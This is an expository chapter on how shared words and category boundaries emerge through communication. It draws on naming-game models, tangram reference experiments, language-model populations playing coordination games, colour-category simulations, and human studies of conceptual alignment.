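Players who use urns learn nothing from a failure, whereas people often pick up a word because they didn't understand it. In the minimal naming game, players can learn from failure too. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues designed the game in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* to find out how little a population needs in order to agree on a name for an object.

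Every agent starts with an empty list of words for the object. In each exchange, a randomly chosen agent speaks to another. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer doesn't have the word, the exchange fails and the hearer adds it to its list. If the hearer has the word, the exchange succeeds and both agents delete every other word from their lists.

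With three agents, a short game might go like this:

| Exchange | Outcome | A's list | B's list | C's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A says "wa" to B | failure | wa | wa | (empty) |
| C says "ki" to B | failure | wa | wa, ki | ki |
| A says "wa" to B | success | wa | wa | ki |
| A says "wa" to C | failure | wa | wa | ki, wa |
| B says "wa" to C | success | wa | wa | wa |

All three now have only the word "wa", and this can't change because every later exchange will succeed. They settled on "wa" by chance. If B had spoken to C in the third exchange, B would have had a 50% chance of saying "ki", and both would then have dropped their other words.

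Unlike the players with urns, these agents can't get stuck. From any position, one agent could by chance speak twice to each of the others and use the same word every time. After the first exchange the hearer has the word, and after the second it has no other. For N agents this takes 2(N − 1) exchanges, or four for A, B and C. Such a run may be very unlikely, but it has some probability p above zero, so the chance that a population still disagrees after k stretches of that length is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

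The proof gives no useful estimate of how long consensus takes. In simulations, Baronchelli and colleagues found that the number of exchanges N agents need to reach consensus grows roughly as N^(3/2). Going from 100 agents to 10,000 therefore takes about 1,000 times as many exchanges in all, but ten times as many per agent.

A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose each agent has n words when the lists are longest. About N/2 different words are in circulation, so the hearer knows the speaker's word with probability about 2n/N. A failure adds one word to the population's lists, and a success removes about 2n. The two effects balance when (2n/N) × 2n is close to 1, so n is proportional to the square root of N. The whole population then holds about N^(3/2) words, and since a failure usually adds only one, accumulating them takes about N^(3/2) exchanges.

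Agreement also comes late and suddenly. Among 1,000 agents, the success rate is still only about 3 percent after 10,000 exchanges. Then one word takes over, more abruptly in larger populations. Baronchelli and colleagues compare this pattern with the S-shaped curve that new words follow as they spread among people.

The game makes the demanding assumption that after a failure the hearer knows which object the speaker meant, for example because the speaker points at it. So the agents must already be able to pick out the same object before they have a word for it.

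### Partners who remember each other

Agents in the naming game use the same list of words with everybody, while people keep track of who they are talking to. The classic evidence comes from a reference game that Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published in 1986. One person describes tangrams, abstract silhouettes made from the pieces of a Chinese puzzle, to another person, who has to find them. The figures have no ordinary names, and the same ones come up round after round.

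When a description fails, the partners repair it. The listener asks a question or offers a different description, and the speaker adds detail or starts again, until both accept that they mean the same figure. Repair serves the same purpose as pointing in the naming game, but the listener takes an active part and may supply the words the partners end up using.

Descriptions get shorter after they succeed. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence and gives an example in which "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" becomes "martini". Descriptions shrink to one or two words after three to six repetitions, depending on the pair. The final descriptions are at least as short as the ones people write for their own later use, and listeners who missed the beginning often can't follow them.

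Hawkins and colleagues build on a standard model of why a speaker would shorten a description. The speaker weighs how well an expression u will pick out the object o against what u costs to say:

U(u; o) = (1 − w) × log L(o | u) − w × c(u)

Here L(o | u) is the probability that the listener picks o after hearing u, c(u) is the cost of u, and w is the weight the speaker gives to saving effort. Suppose there are four figures, w is 0.05 and each word adds 1 to the cost. The eight-word description works 95 percent of the time, so its utility is about −0.45. At first "martini" works no better than a guess among four, and its utility is about −1.44. Once the speaker thinks "martini" will work 90 percent of the time, its utility rises to about −0.16. With these numbers, she should switch to "martini" once she expects it to work about two times in three.

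The short form is a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular partners on how to refer to something. In a 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener with someone new after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again with the new partner. They evidently judged well how much detail each listener needed, since misunderstandings occurred in only about 2.3 percent of cases.

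If every pact stayed within its pair, it would be hard to explain how a stranger in a café understands "espresso". The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted something close to this consequence. He thought communication succeeds through meanings that two people work out as they talk, and concluded that "there is no such thing as a language". Models such as the naming game do produce a community-wide word, but they don't account for pacts.

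Hawkins and colleagues propose a model in which each speaker holds expectations at two levels. Expectations about what a word means to a particular partner change quickly. Expectations about what it means to people in general change slowly, as evidence from several partners accumulates, and the speaker starts from these when talking to a stranger.

A simplified version shows why the number of partners matters more than the number of rounds. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10 percent chance that everyone in her group would understand "martini" for the figure. Otherwise, she thinks, each new person has a 20 percent chance of getting it. She tries it on one newcomer, who understands. By Bayes' rule, the probability that everyone would understand it is now

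0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2),

or about 36 percent. A second newcomer who understands takes it to 74 percent and a third to 93. Ten more successes with the first partner would have left it at 36, because Ana already knew that this person understood.

There is some evidence that people generalize this way. In a 2010 study by Fay and colleagues, communities of eight people played a drawing game in which each person partnered with every other in turn. At the first few changes of partner, players went back to detailed drawings, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark would have predicted. With later partners, they increasingly started from the drawings they had settled on before. The study had only four communities, so Hawkins and colleagues ran a larger experiment with networks of people on the web.

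### Language models in the naming game

Experiments that pair a person with a language model use these tangram results as their baseline. Other researchers test whether a population of models can form a convention without people. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of one model in a naming game. In each exchange, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt included its last five exchanges, but not the fact that it belonged to a population.

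Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game with four models from 2023 and 2024, and all four formed a convention. Three settled on a common letter by round 15, while the oldest, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. The result held in populations of up to 200 agents and with 26 letters to choose from.

In a game with only the letters Q and M, Llama-3.1-70B had no significant preference between the letters at the start. After a success it repeated its letter 99.4 percent of the time, and after a failure it switched to its partner's letter 97.3 percent of the time, a pattern that the classical naming game lacks. If one agent opens with Q and the other with M, both will almost certainly switch and miss each other again, as Ana and her assistant did in the conversation that never settled.

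A small asymmetry in how the model responds to its history breaks the deadlock. In the third exchange, an agent that played Q and then M chooses M 55 percent of the time, and one that played M and then Q chooses M 85 percent of the time. If the same two agents met three times in a row, they would agree on M in the third exchange about 47 percent of the time and on Q about 7 percent. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the effect on the whole population a collective bias, because no individual agent shows it before the game begins.

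The bias also appears with real words. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how four models respond to every possible history and used those responses to simulate populations of different sizes. When the options were "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and GPT and Llama populations on "his", although individual agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies. Above a certain size, which differed by model and word pair, every population that reached consensus chose the same word. Lewis's definition requires an alternative that would have served as well. Either word would have earned these agents the same points, but a large population had practically no chance of settling on the other one.

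To study which learning rule the models follow, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks where each agent could meet only three others. They compared the agents' choices with two rules. Under reinforcement, an agent favours whatever has worked best so far, as in the urn models. Under fictitious play, an agent predicts its partner's next choice from what partners have done recently and picks the best response.

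Reinforcement and fictitious play can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent has chosen P five times, while its partners chose J three times and P twice. P has earned it an average of 10 points and it has never tried J, so under reinforcement it stays with P. Under fictitious play, it estimates a 60 percent chance that a partner will choose J, which makes J worth 40 points on average and P only 10, so it switches. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that fictitious play described the model's choices well, and they conclude that it adapted to what it expected of others and not to its own past rewards. This is closer to Lewis's account, in which expectations sustain a convention, than to the urns. The agents didn't always reach a common letter, and several letters survived in networks with tightly connected clusters.

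Another kind of failure can occur when a model has to judge for itself whether an exchange succeeded. In the classical game, the hearer checks whether the word is on its list. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, let a small model answer yes or no instead, so a hearer could reject a word that was on its list or accept one that wasn't. Their Llama model, at a setting that makes its answers very random, at first accepted up to half of the words that weren't on its list. Even at its least random setting, Phi-3 rejected about a quarter of the words that were on its list, and 150 agents using it failed to agree within 175,000 exchanges. By then, each had more than 30 words on its list.

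### The data-leakage objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the models in the first of these studies formed a convention in any interesting sense. Scientists have written about coordination games for decades, and language models were very probably trained on the results. A model that recognizes the game could then reproduce the behavior described in those results. From the outside, this would look the same as forming a convention from scratch.

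Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognize the game by describing it to 14 of them and questioning each one ten times. Most correctly identified it as a coordination game and repetition as the best move after a success. Fewer, though still many, correctly predicted how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the last matching word, which makes later matches on that word more likely anyway.

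Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the cutting down is a standard part of the naming game, and that it can't explain how pairs who have settled on different words come to share one. On leakage, they point out that the prompt describes a game between two players, and that all the models they tested, when asked whether they faced one opponent or a population, answered one opponent. The advice to lock in the first letter that works would also fail in a population, because different pairs would lock in different letters and the population would never agree.

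They also mention results that a memorized script would not produce. A small group of agents that kept using another letter could overturn an established convention, although an agent following the textbook would have stayed with the majority. Even without this pressure, populations of Llama-3.1-70B sometimes switched from a convention to the letter that the model's collective bias favoured.

The reply makes it implausible that the models recited the outcome for the whole population. It is weaker evidence that they worked out for themselves the local rule of repeating what succeeded. Flint Ashery and colleagues don't think they need to show this, because an agent could reasonably infer the rule from the prompt. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge a human parallel, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. Where a partner learned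 to repeat what works doesn't affect whether communication leads to a common word. The leakage objection therefore matters less here than it does for anyone who wants to use the models as stand-ins for people.

### How closely the models resemble people

In August 2026, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested them in that role in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, running the game with 12 small models that anyone can download, again with 24 agents and ten names. A convention always formed in the human experiments he used for comparison. Ten of the models also formed one reliably, and much faster than the classical naming game predicts. Six of those ten met his criterion for a convention after 50 exchanges, the earliest point at which his test could detect one.

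Bin Tareaf had kept records for five of these models, and they show why. In each, the first twenty exchanges were all matches on the first name in the list, so the agents had nothing to negotiate. He then gave each agent the names in a different order. The same five models now took between 75 and 129 exchanges, although each population still ended up with the name it had chosen before. So the agents shared a preference for a particular name, and seeing the names in the same order had made it easier to act on.

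Even with shuffled lists, the models that reached a convention did so between 2 and 28 times faster than a simulation of the classical game, which needed a median of 2,076 exchanges. Because the comparison is with a simulation, it doesn't establish how much faster the models are than people. But the speed difference suggests that some of the apparent convergence through communication in these populations is agreement the models already had, which is unsurprising for copies of one model.

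The other comparison is of how easily a minority can overturn a convention. Researchers add committed agents, who always use a different word, and look for the smallest share that gets everyone else to switch. In experiments with people by Centola and colleagues, this tipping point lay between 21 and 25 percent. For the models of Flint Ashery and colleagues, it ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which word the majority held. Bin Tareaf could estimate it for seven of his models. Two tipped at 20 percent and five at 30 or 40, all outside the human range. Each figure is the smallest share he tested that worked, and all are multiples of ten, so a model listed at 30 may tip at a lower share, closer to the human range.

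The tipping point also depends on who talks to whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents from recorded model responses. In networks where a few agents had very many contacts, the median tipping point was 3 percent when the committed agents held those well-connected positions, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they held the positions with the fewest contacts. A single percentage for language models therefore means little, and the human figure probably depends on the network too.

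Passaro and colleagues also recall that people in one laboratory experiment formed a common convention when anyone could meet anyone, but not when each person had only four contacts in a random network. Most of the simulated models managed it with four contacts, though up to 12 times more slowly than in a fully mixed population. (The simulations could run for 100,000 rounds, far longer than anyone would keep people in a laboratory.)

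### What the rules leave alone

Ana and her assistant could use either learning rule to settle on "hot" for a glass of water at 60 degrees. In the naming game, each would have a list of words for that glass, and a success would delete everything except "hot" from both lists. It wouldn't change their lists for a glass at 45 degrees. Baronchelli and colleagues rely on this independence when they simplify a world of many objects to a single one. The urn rule also keeps states independent, with a separate urn for each. So if Ana and the assistant use different words at 45 degrees, neither rule will help them agree until they communicate about that glass.

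They could play a separate game for every temperature. With 101 whole degrees from 0 to 100, this is just about feasible in a kitchen. Colours have three dimensions, and dividing each as finely would take more than a million games. People and language models extend a word from one case to similar ones rather than learning it one shade at a time. How far they extend it depends on what each already treats as similar, and neither rule changes that.

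The experiments have the same gap. Two people who agree to call one figure "martini" can keep finding it even if they would disagree about which other figures look like a martini glass. The letters in most of the language-model games don't stand for anything, so they have no boundaries on which the agents could agree or disagree. These rules explain only agreement on labels. For communication to move a category boundary, success or failure with one item has to change something, such as a prototype, that also determines how an agent classifies similar items.

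## How talking can move category boundaries

In the game with jugs and flags, players earned nothing for choosing the wrong vessel, however close it was to the right one. If near misses earned partial credit, players could score higher by moving a word's boundary.

### Credit for near misses

Jäger and van Rooij, in *Language Structure*, analyse a game of this kind about colours. Chance picks a colour m with probability π(m). The speaker sees it and sends one of a few fixed signals. The hearer sees only the signal and picks a colour in turn. If S is the speaker's rule for turning colours into signals and R the hearer's rule for turning signals into colours, both players earn

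u(S, R) = Σ π(m) × sim(m, R(S(m))).

The sum runs over all colours, and sim is the similarity between two colours, which is 1 when they are identical and falls with distance.

If the speaker knows which colour the hearer will pick for each signal, her best reply is to send the signal whose colour is nearest to the one she sees. This rule divides the space into a Voronoi tessellation with the hearer's colours as prototypes. The hearer's best reply is to pick, for each signal, the colour with the highest average similarity to the colours the speaker uses it for, which is usually near the middle of the region. In an equilibrium, each player's rule is a best reply to the other's. If the space is closed and the probabilities and similarities are continuous, some pair of rules earns the highest possible payoff. Neither player can do better by changing only their own rule, so that pair is an equilibrium.

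Suppose Ana and her assistant have two words, "cool" and "hot", for water that is equally likely to have any temperature from 0 to 100 degrees. At first, Ana calls water "cool" below 30 degrees and "hot" above it, so the assistant's best guesses are 15 for "cool" and 65 for "hot". Given those guesses, Ana does better to switch words at 40, halfway between them. The assistant's best guesses then become 20 and 70, which moves Ana's boundary to 45. The next round moves it to 47.5, and each round halves the remaining distance to 50. A glass at 42 degrees was "hot" at the start and is "cool" at the end, even if nobody mentioned a glass at that temperature.

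The pressure on the boundary is weak, though. The assistant's guess is off by 14.5 degrees on average at the start and 12.5 at the end, but the average error is already down to 12.6 with the boundary at 45. Partners who learn from noisy experience could easily stop several degrees short of the optimum, because moving the boundary the last few degrees barely improves the guesses.

Jäger and van Rooij don't assume that speakers calculate any of this. They note that people hear and interpret their own utterances, and that using or hearing an expression makes them more likely to use it again soon. If a speaker interprets her own word as something close to what she meant, her habits of producing and interpreting it strengthen each other. Successful habits then spread through her usage much as well-adapted variants spread through a species. Jäger and van Rooij simulated this with a disc of small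 squares in place of colours, and the stable states were Voronoi tessellations.

How often each colour comes up also affects which divisions can last. In a simplified example, only four colours come up often. Red is slightly more common than green, followed by blue and then yellow. Blue and green are the most alike, and red and yellow the next most alike. Suppose a speaker with two words uses one for red and the other for the rest. The hearer takes the second word to mean green, the most common of the three. Yellow is closer to red than to green, so the speaker does better using red's word for yellow. By the same reasoning, the only division that uses both words and can last is red and yellow against green and blue. Languages with just two basic colour words do group red and yellow together (with white), and green and blue together (with black). Jäger and van Rooij say that they chose the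 numbers to get this pattern, so the example shows only that such a mechanism could produce it.

Warglien and Gärdenfors treat the colour game as a case of their fixpoint model. They add that adding a new word changes only the boundaries around it, so learners needn't revise their whole vocabulary. But both players in the game already measure similarity in the same way, and the payoff moves boundaries within that shared similarity structure.

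### Feedback from wrong guesses

In *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*, Steels and Belpaeme simulate ten agents that start with no colour categories and have to build their own. The agents see 1,269 Munsell chips, the standard colour samples that anthropologists use, through a three-dimensional model of human colour vision. Each category is a set of bell-shaped units, and each unit responds most strongly to one colour. An agent puts a chip into the category that responds to it most.

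Each agent first plays a discrimination game alone. It sees four clearly different chips, one of which is the topic, and succeeds if the topic falls into a category that contains none of the other three. After a success, it strengthens each unit of that category in proportion to how strongly the unit responded. After a failure, it creates a new category centred on the topic if its success rate is below 95 percent. Otherwise, it adds a unit for the topic to the best-matching category. All units weaken slightly after every game, so categories that an agent never uses disappear.

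Within 1,000 games, agents playing alone discriminated almost perfectly, but they formed different categories even though they had the same chips, visual system and task. Steels and Belpaeme measured the average distance between agents' category systems, which would be zero if all the systems were identical. It was between 9.2 and 9.8 within each of five populations, and only slightly more, 10.1 to 11.3, between agents from different populations.

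Steels and Belpaeme then added a guessing game, which works as follows:

1. Two agents see the same four chips, and only the speaker knows which is the topic. The speaker looks for a category that singles it out. If there is none, the game fails.
2. The speaker says the word most strongly linked to that category, or invents a word if it has none.
3. If the hearer doesn't know the word, the game fails and the speaker points to the topic. The hearer finds a category that singles out the topic, creating one if necessary, and links the word to it.
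4. If the hearer does know the word, it points to the chip that best fits the linked category. When this is the right chip, both agents strengthen the link by 0.1 and weaken competing links by the same amount. They also strengthen the category. When it is the wrong chip, they weaken the link, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer adjusts both its category and its words.

In the last step, a category that discriminates well but keeps causing misunderstandings gets less reinforcement than one that also works in conversation, so categories that other agents don't share tend to fade. After 10,000 games, the agents communicated successfully about 90 percent of the time, and the distance between the categories of agents in the same population had fallen to between 0.30 and 0.55. The distance between separate populations was still about ten times larger, at 3.8 to 6.1, because each had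 settled on its own way of dividing up the colours.

Steels and Belpaeme also conclude that if agents form categories alone before learning words for them, their categories diverge too much for them to communicate successfully. This is relevant to any system trained before it meets its partner, although such a system may have learned its categories from data full of human language, which these agents lacked.

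Steels and Belpaeme also tested whether agents without language would form the same categories if they saw a more realistic range of colours. Real scenes have far more dull colours than bright ones, so learners might all pick up the same clusters. Steels and Belpaeme replaced the chips with 25,000 pixels from photographs of either nature or cities. The agents' categories became more alike, and a different clustering method gave about half the variation that it gave for evenly spread colours, but neither method led all the agents to the same categories.

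Inheritance can produce the same agreement between agents' categories as communication. In another simulation, agents inherited their categories and never communicated. The half that discriminated best left slightly mutated copies of themselves, and after 50 generations the distance between agents' categories within a population was at most 0.40.

All of these agents also have identical colour vision. Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objects that the procedure leaves out much of the important variation among people who categorize colours. Steels and Belpaeme cite genetic evidence that 15 to 20 percent of Caucasian women have the potential for four types of colour receptor instead of three. The difference between a person and a camera may be even larger. So the simulation is good evidence that feedback can produce category agreement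 among agents with the same colour vision, but weaker evidence that it can do so when their vision differs.

### One name for several categories

Talking can also move a word's boundary without changing the finer distinctions beneath it. This happens in the category game in *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories* (Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto, 2008). Each stimulus is a number between 0 and 1, and each player starts with one unnamed category covering the whole range.

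In each game, two players see at least two stimuli, and the speaker picks one as the topic. If another stimulus falls into the same category as the topic, the speaker splits the category halfway between the two stimuli. Both parts keep the old words, and each gets its own new word. The speaker then uses the word that last succeeded for the topic's category, or the newest word if none has succeeded yet. The remaining rules resemble those of the naming game, except that words belong to categories instead of single objects. After a failure, the hearer may also have to split a category before it adds the word.

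In simulations with 100 players, the players' category boundaries never lined up well. They typically scored between 60 and 70 percent on a measure that equals 100 percent when two players' boundaries coincide. Yet communication succeeded more than 80 percent of the time in every simulation, and more than 90 percent of the time in most.

Puglisi and colleagues explain the difference by what they call word contagion. Suppose Ana calls water "hot" from 42 degrees up. Her assistant has one category from 41 to 48 degrees, which it calls "warm", and another above 48, which it calls "hot". They are looking at a glass at 45 degrees and a glass of iced water, and Ana asks for the "hot" one. The assistant doesn't use "hot" for either glass, so the exchange fails. Ana points to the glass she meant, and the assistant adds "hot" as a second word for its category from 41 to 48. The next time Ana uses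 "hot" for a glass in that range, the exchange succeeds and the assistant deletes "warm" from the category. Its word "hot" now starts at 41 degrees instead of 48, one degree below Ana's boundary. The assistant can still use its boundary at 48 to tell two glasses apart, but it now uses the same word on both sides.

A glass at 41.5 degrees could have interrupted this. Ana and the assistant both call it "warm", so they would have succeeded with that word, and the assistant would have deleted "hot" again. Such interruptions are common when the partners already agree about most of a category and rare when they disagree about most of it, so large disagreements tend to close, while small ones can last.

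Puglisi and colleagues call a group of categories that share a name a linguistic category. The match between players' boundaries for these groups reached 90 percent or more. There were also few linguistic categories. A player who can distinguish stimuli 0.01 units apart needs at least 100 categories to do so, but the number of different names levels off far below 100 and stops depending on how finely the player can perceive. Puglisi and colleagues compare this with colour. Many languages have around ten colour words, although the eye can distinguish far more shades.

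Steels and Belpaeme's agents came to share categories, whereas these players mainly share the names for their categories. Both populations would succeed around 90 percent of the time in a reference game. To tell the populations apart, an experimenter would have to test which items with the same name each agent can distinguish.

### Changing what counts

Boundaries can move even when every prototype stays where it is, if the partners change how much attention they pay to each dimension. Suppose A and B sort pebbles by size and darkness with two invented words, "ba" and "du". A's prototypes are at (1, 1) for "ba" and (5, 3) for "du", where the first number is size and the second is darkness. B's are at (1, 4) and (5, 0). They come across a pebble at (2.5, 4). Each uses the word with the nearer prototype, and these are the squared distances:

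| | A to "ba" | A to "du" | B to "ba" | B to "du" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dimensions count equally | 11.25 | 7.25 | 2.25 | 22.25 |
| Darkness counts a tenth as much | 3.15 | 6.35 | 2.25 | 7.85 |

With equal weights, A says "du" and B says "ba". Once both multiply the squared difference in darkness by 0.1, A also says "ba".

The same change helps with pebbles they have never seen. If w is the weight on darkness and y is a pebble's darkness, A switches from "ba" to "du" at size 3 − w(y − 2)/2, and B switches at size 3 + w(y − 2). The gap between their boundaries is therefore

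1.5 × w × |y − 2|,

and it shrinks in proportion to w. If pebbles are spread evenly over sizes from 0 to 6 and darkness from 0 to 4, A and B disagree about 25 percent of them with equal weights and about 2.5 percent afterwards.

The improvement also shrinks differences in darkness, which becomes a problem when somebody needs to talk about shades. Two pebbles of the same size at opposite ends of the darkness scale used to be 4 units apart and are now less than 1.3 apart. A could also have made the adjustment alone, since any weight below 0.5 leads A to say "ba" for the pebble at (2.5, 4). The partners would then use the same word but judge similarity differently, so their category agreement would improve while their similarity agreement got worse.

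Attention can also determine which distinction gets words. For example, two partners might have only two words for teas that vary in temperature and strength, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the words for "hot" and "cool" is an equilibrium in the colour game's terms, as is using them for "strong" and "weak", and both score the same. If the loss from a wrong guess grows with squared distance, both are also stable, because each round of adjustment removes a third of any small tilt in the boundary. Caring more about temperature effectively stretches that axis. Once the stretch exceeds about 22 percent, a small tilt in the boundary between strong and weak grows instead of shrinking, and the pair drifts towards words for temperature.

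Partners can reverse a change of attention, so it suits a conversation better than a permanent change of concepts would. Stolk, Verhagen and Toni, in *Conceptual Alignment*, argue that people who talk to each other build a "fleeting" conceptual space together. On this view, a word's meaning isn't fixed but depends on the space the speakers have built so far, and they use words to check and show that they understand each other. Stolk and colleagues don't describe this as reweighting attention, but reweighting is a simple way for a shared space to last only as long as a conversation.

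Their main example is a game in which two people communicate by moving shapes on a digital board. One of them knows where both shapes should end up and has five seconds to show this by moving her own shape. She might pause on a square to show her partner where to put a triangle. Some players wiggle their shape to show which way the triangle should point, and in some pairs the number of wiggles comes to stand for the number of quarter turns. Others leave the square in the direction the triangle should point. The same movement can mean different things to different pairs, or to the same pair at different times.

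After a misunderstanding, players changed their movements in ways that depended on which mistake their partner had made. This is hard to explain with a rule based only on success and failure, such as the urn rule in the signalling game. Responding to the specific mistake also helps to explain why people settle on new signals faster than simulated agents do. Stolk and colleagues note that people often resolve a new signal at the first attempt, whereas simulated agents need thousands of exchanges. In Steels and Belpaeme's simulation, each of the ten agents took part in about 2,000 of the 10,000 games.

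### Do people's categories move?

The models show that communication could change categories. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does so in people, using shapes that partners had never discussed. The study analysed 151 pairs. Its tangrams came in sets of three that looked alike, such as three figures resembling a person walking. The partners first separately described two tangrams from each of ten sets. They then played a reference game with the third tangram from each set. Five of these tangrams were targets in all five blocks, and the other five only once. Finally, both partners described the original 20 tangrams again, without feedback.

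The partners' descriptions of the undiscussed tangrams became more alike, which would not have happened if a convention like "happy dog" worked as a proper name, belonging to one figure and having no effect on the others. The change was small, at 0.03 (95 percent credible interval 0.02 to 0.03) on a measure of text similarity that gives identical descriptions a score of 1.

Practice at describing tangrams might account for some of this, since two people could drift towards the same style without influencing each other's concepts. But if conventions spread to similar shapes, the increase should be larger in sets whose third member was repeatedly a target than in the other sets. The credible interval for this difference included zero, although Ji and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 15.53 in favour of a difference, which is equivalent to the 94 percent posterior probability they give.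 The study therefore provides good evidence that partners describe new shapes more alike after a game, and moderate evidence that the repeated use of a convention is the cause.

The effect also had the shape we would expect from a conceptual space. Ji and colleagues compared each player's descriptions during the game with that player's later descriptions of undiscussed tangrams. The more alike two tangrams looked, the more alike their descriptions were, and a curve that rose faster at high similarity fitted the data better than a straight line. This resembles Roger Shepard's law of generalization, under which the probability that people extend what they have learned about one item to another falls exponentially with the distance between the two. In the terms used here, the results concern category agreement because they are about words for new items, but the experiment didn't locate the boundary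 of any word.

Testing whether people agree on how similar things are requires a measure that doesn't rely on words. In *Fine-tuning conceptual structure of referents through coordinated interaction*, Poncelet-Romaneli, Glasman and colleagues had people use a slider to rate the similarity of all 66 pairs of 12 tangrams. Participants did this alone, before and after a conversation in which partners played 24 rounds of a reference game and agreed on a one-word label for each figure. The researchers compared real partners with pseudo-pairs of people who had done the same tasks with different partners.

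Before the conversation, the ratings of real partners had an average correlation of 0.43, and those of pseudo-pairs 0.40, which is no reliable difference. Afterwards the correlations fell to 0.35 and 0.28, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Everyone's judgments became more idiosyncratic, so partners agreed less after talking than before, but their judgments diverged less than those of pseudo-pairs.

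That pattern would make sense if each pair had developed its own way of seeing the figures. But the study is only a first indication. Poncelet-Romaneli and colleagues call it exploratory, and its final sample had 14 pairs. They tested the gap separately before and after the conversation, but did not report a test of whether it had grown. The partners had also just settled on shared labels, so a person who rated two figures as similar may have been comparing the labels.

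A second measure has a similar difficulty. Participants heard a label and decided as fast as they could whether it matched a picture. For the tangrams, reaction times correlated at 0.28 between real partners and 0.10 in pseudo-pairs. For drawings of common objects that had not come up in the conversation, the two correlations were almost equal. But each pair had chosen its own labels, so real partners heard the same labels, while people in pseudo-pairs could hear different ones. Poncelet-Romaneli and colleagues adjusted statistically for the length of the labels and how easy they were to confuse, but other differences between the labels may remain.

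Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) had people play an online game, alone or in groups of different sizes, in which they named shapes from a continuum of ambiguous figures. Individuals and small groups ended up with category systems that differed greatly from one another, while large populations repeatedly arrived at similar systems despite having no contact with each other. Chance events early on can decide which label a small group adopts, but more labels compete in a large group, and those that appeal to more people are more likely to spread.

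This result qualifies Steels and Belpaeme's finding that separate populations of ten always developed different categories. It also fits the naming-game experiments in which large populations of language models almost always chose the same word. But one person and one AI system are the smallest possible group, so their shared categories could easily be peculiar to them.

### When the features cannot change

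A person can learn to see a figure differently, but many artificial agents can't, because their designers fix the part of the system that turns an image into features before the agents start to communicate. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) studied word learning in such agents. All of them used DINOv2, a pretrained vision network that did not change as they learned. They learned invented words such as "slithy" and "vorpal" from a few example images, then had to name new images and find images that fitted a word.

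The learners' accuracy on a word depended on what it covered. Words for a single existing category, such as frogs, were the easiest. Words that joined two categories were learnable when the categories were close together in DINOv2's space, but accuracy fell to near chance as the categories got further apart. The simplest learner in the study shows why, because it stores the average of a word's examples as its prototype. For a word that meant "nearly freezing or nearly boiling", the average would be about 50 degrees, which the word doesn't cover. Learners that stored the individual examples were better at finding images for a word, especially when it covered several similar but distinct kinds of thing.

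Vera also checked whether distance in the vision network mattered more than relatedness in meaning. For pairs of categories where the two measures disagreed, visual distance explained about 24 percent of the variation in accuracy that relatedness left unexplained, while relatedness explained 0.2 percent of the variation that visual distance left unexplained. The features an agent starts with thus affect which words a partner can teach it.

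Several agents learned from different examples, then gave each other feedback and settled on a shared vocabulary. Comparison with agents that received no feedback showed that most of the agreement came from the vision network all the agents shared. Feedback refined the agreement without substantially reorganizing the agents' representations. The design guaranteed part of this result because the vision network could not change. This is still a clear case of agents agreeing on words while their similarity structure stays the same.

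From all this one can derive a prediction about AI systems. Suppose a system gives an item x the word whose prototype p makes

Σ wᵢ × (φᵢ(x) − pᵢ)²

smallest, where φᵢ(x) is the value of feature i for that item and wᵢ is the weight on that feature. Only a change in the prototypes, the weights or the features themselves can move a boundary. If feedback merely records that this particular glass goes by the name "hot", the other glasses keep their names. If it shifts a prototype, nearby items may change category, but the system judges similarity as before. If it shifts the weights, both can change. And if two items have exactly the same features, no change of prototypes or weights will ever separate them, so a partner who needs that distinction can't teach it without changing the features.

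Interaction should move an AI system's categories only if the learning signal can change its representations (its features or prototypes) or the weight it gives to each feature. The category game is a partial exception. Each name in the game belongs to a whole category, so learning a name can move a word's boundary, but only to a boundary that the agent has already drawn between categories.

Large neural networks don't store one prototype per word, but the same reasoning applies to them. A language model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed during a conversation. The model can still adjust to what it reads in that conversation, which researchers call in-context adaptation. This could work like the temporary change of attention between A and B. The network itself doesn't keep the adjustment for the next conversation. Developers can change the model more permanently by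 training it on communicative success.

An experimenter could test this prediction by asking the model to name new items close to a boundary after a successful reference game, and then asking it the same questions in a fresh conversation. If its answers shift after the game but return to their old values in the fresh conversation, the boundary moved only for the original conversation. If they don't shift even after the game, either the partners agreed only on labels or the person did all the adapting.

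## Why communication can succeed without shared concepts

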